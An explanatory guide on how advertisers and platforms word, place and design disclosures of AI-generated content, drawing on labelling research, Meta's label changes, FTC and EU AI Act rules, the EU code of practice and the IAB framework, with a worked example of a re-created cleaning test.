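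Wu and colleagues assume that the platform sets the penalty for concealing AI use to maximise its own profit. When AI work is poor, the penalty is heavy, because labels discourage creators from posting poor work. As AI improves, the platform relaxes the penalty and eventually drops it, because labels lower the value of good content that earns it money. The platform profits from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. Compared with relying on detection alone, requiring disclosure always reduces both the amount of unlabelled AI content and creators' total profit. It raises the average quality of content only if AI work is worse than handmade work.

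The model includes no misleading content. Viewers who don't learn about the AI enjoy the work at its full value, so concealment doesn't harm them, and labels can look more wasteful than they are. If the model included viewers who lose money because of a false belief, penalising concealment would stay worthwhile for the public for longer as AI improves, but the platform's incentives wouldn't necessarily change. A legislator who wants truthful disclosure therefore can't rely on platforms to keep penalising concealment.

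The same arithmetic extends to a threshold rule, under which the platform must show not only that a file contains AI content but also that the AI use could mislead people about something important. Suppose it can show this in only half of the cases it detects, so its chance of catching a breach falls from 60% to 30%. With no penalty, an advertiser who knows that a label is due would then apply it only if it cost less than about 8% of the advertisement's value, compared with 23% under the blanket rule. A threshold therefore needs heavier penalties than a blanket rule to get the same honesty from the same advertisers.

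## Writing and placing the disclosure

An advertiser's AI disclosure should correct the false belief that made it necessary. "Made with AI" does little to correct that belief because the phrase could describe almost any content. The table compares this wording with two narrower notices.

| Wording | Belief it corrects | What viewers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" | Nobody used AI | Which part AI made, and whether the product looks like the picture |
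| "This person is AI-generated" | A real person posed or spoke | Whether any real customer had the experience she describes |
| "Image simulated; actual product differs" | The picture shows the product accurately | How the product differs |

The second notice would work when Mia, the invented influencer, models a jacket, because her followers would probably mistake her for a real person. An advertiser that prints the third notice admits that its picture is wrong but doesn't give shoppers the right colour or size.

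The resort with the AI-generated family could write, "The guests shown are AI-generated. The hotel and beach are real." Without the second sentence, some travellers might doubt that the beach is real, because readers tend to assume that "AI-generated" means AI did everything, as Altay and Gilardi found with headlines.

The IAB recommends naming what AI made, with labels such as "AI-generated person", "AI-generated likeness" and "AI-generated voice". It prefers "AI-generated spokesperson" to "synthetically produced asset". These labels are more useful than Google's "created or edited with AI", but "AI-generated image" under a picture of a sofa still leaves shoppers unsure whether the shop sells that sofa.

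### What people take the words to mean

Researchers distinguish *process labels*, which describe how content was made, from *harm labels*, which warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues tested both. According to LeeYouk, both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a process label alone barely changed whether people intended to engage with them. Harm labels and combined labels did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation.

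Labels that warn of harm, such as "may mislead", suit a platform labelling other people's posts. An advertiser that thinks its own advertisement needs such a warning should change the advertisement.

The wording of a label meant to describe how content was made can imply that the content is misleading. Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, asked more than 5,100 people in five countries what they understood by nine possible terms. People consistently linked "AI generated", "Generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with content made using AI, whether or not it was misleading. They linked "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" with misleading content. "Manipulated" would therefore be a poor label for a photograph in which AI was used to extend a plain sky.

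The second draft of the EU's code of practice, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, suggested "Manipulated with AI" as one possible label. The final icons use "modified", which is better because it describes the edit without implying bad faith.

The reason given for using AI can also affect how people react. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave a plain disclaimer. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. The privacy explanation may work partly by correcting a belief, since readers learn that a real person stands behind the generated face, which they don't learn from the cost explanation. A cobbler who made the boots but disliked being photographed could say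 so in one line.

In another experiment LeeYouk describes, readers said they preferred detailed disclosures about AI use and human oversight in news. Those who saw them checked the sources more often, but trusted the news less and were less likely to subscribe. A publisher may reasonably accept that loss if the detail corrects something important, but much of the detail in such notices probably doesn't.

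The EU code allows a disclosure to have two layers, so the visible part can be short. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that signatories must make the first layer visible without the viewer having to do anything. The code encourages them to add a second layer that people can open for details, such as which face in a picture AI has altered. The words that correct the false belief belong in the first layer, because many people will never open the second.

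### How Meta changed its label

Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs because editing software can add technical marks to a file when a photographer makes a small repair. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game. The label would have misled anyone who took it literally into thinking that software had generated the image.

After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people can tap for an explanation. In September 2024 it moved the label into the post's menu for content only edited with AI, but kept it on the post itself for AI-generated content. Users who open the label can see whether Meta relied on a technical signal or on the uploader's declaration, according to LeeYouk. In 2025 Meta announced that advertisements made with its own AI tools would carry the label beside "Sponsored" if the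 tool had generated a photorealistic person. Otherwise the label might appear only in the menu.

The "AI info" label no longer misrepresents the photographers' work, but only because it conveys almost nothing to people who don't tap it. Whether content was generated or edited is also a poor guide to whether it needs a visible label. Swapping a politician's face into a real photograph is an edit, but it is much more likely to mislead people than a generated picture of a meadow.

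### Where the notice has to appear

US law sets no general size or duration for AI notices. The FTC requires disclosures to be *clear and conspicuous*, which its endorsement guides define as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. If the claim that needs correcting is visual, the disclosure should be visual too, and if the advertisement makes the claim in both pictures and sound, the disclosure should appear in both. Text should stand out through its size, contrast, position and time on screen, and a spoken notice should be slow and loud enough to follow. Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable, so placing it behind a link or in a menu isn't enough. If the advertisement targets older people, the FTC considers whether they would notice and understand the disclosure.

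The EU's AI Act requires a clear and distinguishable notice by the time of first exposure. The European Commission counts each person's first exposure separately, so the notice must be there for every new viewer. If viewers are likely to join partway through, a notice at the start isn't enough, and the deployer should repeat it where possible. If the content targets children, the notice has to be simple enough for them to understand and in an official language of their country.

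The EU code and the IAB's framework give more specific rules for each format. The code's rules in the table come from Wilson Sonsini and from DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

| Format | EU code | IAB framework, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Where people will notice it, such as a top corner | Near the image when feasible |
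| Video | At the start, and at intervals in long or live video | On the first frame, and throughout |
| Audio | Spoken notice at the start | Spoken notice just before or after the AI-generated part, repeated at least once if the advertisement exceeds 60 seconds |
| Text | Near the headline or in the colophon | Generally no label |

For video, the IAB's list of formats requires a label on the first frame and throughout, but its general requirements accept either one. Advertisers should do both, because many people will miss a label that appears only on the first frame.

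For text labels, the IAB adopts a minimum contrast of 4.5:1 from web accessibility guidelines. The formula is

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. White letters on a cream wall with a brightness of 0.8 score 1.05 / 0.85, or about 1.2, and are nearly invisible. Black letters on the same wall score 0.85 / 0.05, or 17.

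The March draft of the EU code set the same minimum contrast for icons. The EU's icons come in solid and half-transparent versions. The half-transparent ones need care because half-transparent black letters have a contrast ratio of only about 4:1, even on pure white.

Labels also draw attention away from the picture. In the eye-tracking part of their experiment, Mitrevska and colleagues found that people looked at more points on labelled faces but more briefly at each, and spent no longer on the face overall. A short label close to what it describes should therefore distract viewers from the ad less than a long one across the frame.

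### Icons

The EU offers a basic icon with the letters "AI" and two variants, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. A deployer can add its own text to the basic icon. In user tests, the basic icon did better on every measure when it had a text label such as "modified", according to the Commission's icon page for the code by Bontcheva and colleagues. DLA Piper explains that the code accepts the icon alone and only encourages adding a label. Since a single word makes the icon clearer, deployers have little reason to leave it out.

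The IAB prefers text too, but its first version lets advertisers use a sparkle or star symbol if text would seriously weaken the advertisement. According to Marketing Dive, the second version lets US advertisers use either the sparkle or a text label. The IAB chose the sparkle because several platforms already use similar symbols for AI. But many apps put a sparkle on buttons that start an AI feature, so viewers may think it is a button. In an advertisement for floor polish, they will probably think it represents shine. An advertiser that relies on a sparkle to correct a false belief should first test whether viewers know what it means.

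### How disclosures fail

Advertisers put some disclosures where people are unlikely to see them. The Commission's examples are notices in a manual, under layers of menus, or in terms of use. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), written for web designers, adds a barely visible icon, a note in the footer and a label that flashes for a second. Google's disclosure panel, which people open from a menu, would fail for the same reason if it were the only notice on a deep fake in the EU.

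Other disclosures disappear when people share the content. A caption stays behind when someone saves the picture, and a screenshot drops the metadata. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues that LeeYouk cites, platforms also commonly removed machine-readable signals after upload. The EU code therefore requires deployers to embed the label in the content unless the platform can display it over the content (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The icon must remain visible when people download or reshare the file.

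The IAB gives similar advice but lets advertisers rely on a platform's automatic label if it is clear enough, though they remain responsible if it isn't. This is risky because, in the same audit, the platforms failed to label 39% of the files that carried standard marks. An advertiser that leaves off its own label to avoid repetition may end up with none. The platform's buttons or captions can also cover an embedded label, so the advertiser should check the finished post on a phone.

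DLA Piper describes how an AI supplier, an agency and a production company may each assume that one of the others is adding the label, and nobody finds out it is missing until a regulator complains. The simplest protection is a contract that names who adds the label and who checks the published version.

### Why a label doesn't cure a false claim

Suppose the retailer's AI-generated picture shows a sofa with a seat 65 centimetres deep, but the real seat is 50 centimetres deep. Shoppers may wrongly believe that the picture is a photograph and that they can curl up on the sofa. The label "AI-generated image" corrects only the first belief. A shopper who reads and believes it will still expect a deep seat, because she assumes the retailer asked the software to draw the sofa it sells. The retailer could check this by adding a question about seat depth to its copy test. The label would probably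 reduce the number of shoppers who think they saw a photograph but barely change the answers about depth.

Some shoppers might become more cautious after reading the label, but they couldn't know what to be cautious about. They would distrust an accurate generated picture as much as an exaggerated one, so they would trust honest retailers less too.

A more specific notice, such as "actual seat depth 50 cm", gives the correct depth, but the picture still shows the wrong one, and many people will look only at the picture. US law lets an advertiser use a disclosure to qualify a claim, for example by explaining that colours vary between screens, but not to withdraw in small print a claim made in large pictures. Since the retailer knows the correct depth, it can generate an accurate picture for less than it would cost to defend the wrong one.

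### From the false belief to the finished label

The cleaning company's generated video, in which one wipe lifts red wine from a white carpet, is an example of how to make these choices together. Suppose the video lasts 20 seconds and will run on social media in the US and the EU. The narrator says, "Watch one wipe lift red wine." The company has removed the stain with one wipe in a real test on white wool carpet. In a copy test of the video, half the viewers say they watched that real test.

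The product claim is true, so viewers are misled about the evidence for it, as in the Rapid Shave case. The company's best choice is to film the test, which removes the need for a notice. If it keeps the generated video, it has to tell viewers that they are seeing a re-creation.

The company labels the video "AI-generated re-creation of our lab test", which describes both the video and the evidence behind it. "Made with AI" is too weak, because viewers could think that AI had only brightened real footage. "Simulated" avoids that problem but may suggest that nobody ran the test. For the EU, the company puts the basic "AI" icon in front of the label. A link below the video leads to the details: the type of carpet, how long the wine had been on it, and how many times the company ran the test.

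The script also has to change, because "Watch" invites viewers to treat the video as proof, which contradicts the label. The new line is "In our lab test, one wipe lifted red wine from white wool carpet. This is a computer re-creation." The spoken notice is necessary because viewers get the claim from both the narration and the pictures.

The disclosure stays in the top left corner for the whole video, away from the platform's buttons and captions. The designer changes the letters from white to black because the white ones nearly vanish against the carpet. The words are part of the video file, so they remain when someone downloads and reposts it.

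The company then shows the finished video to a new group of likely buyers and asks what they saw. If many of them still say they watched a real test, the company should film one.
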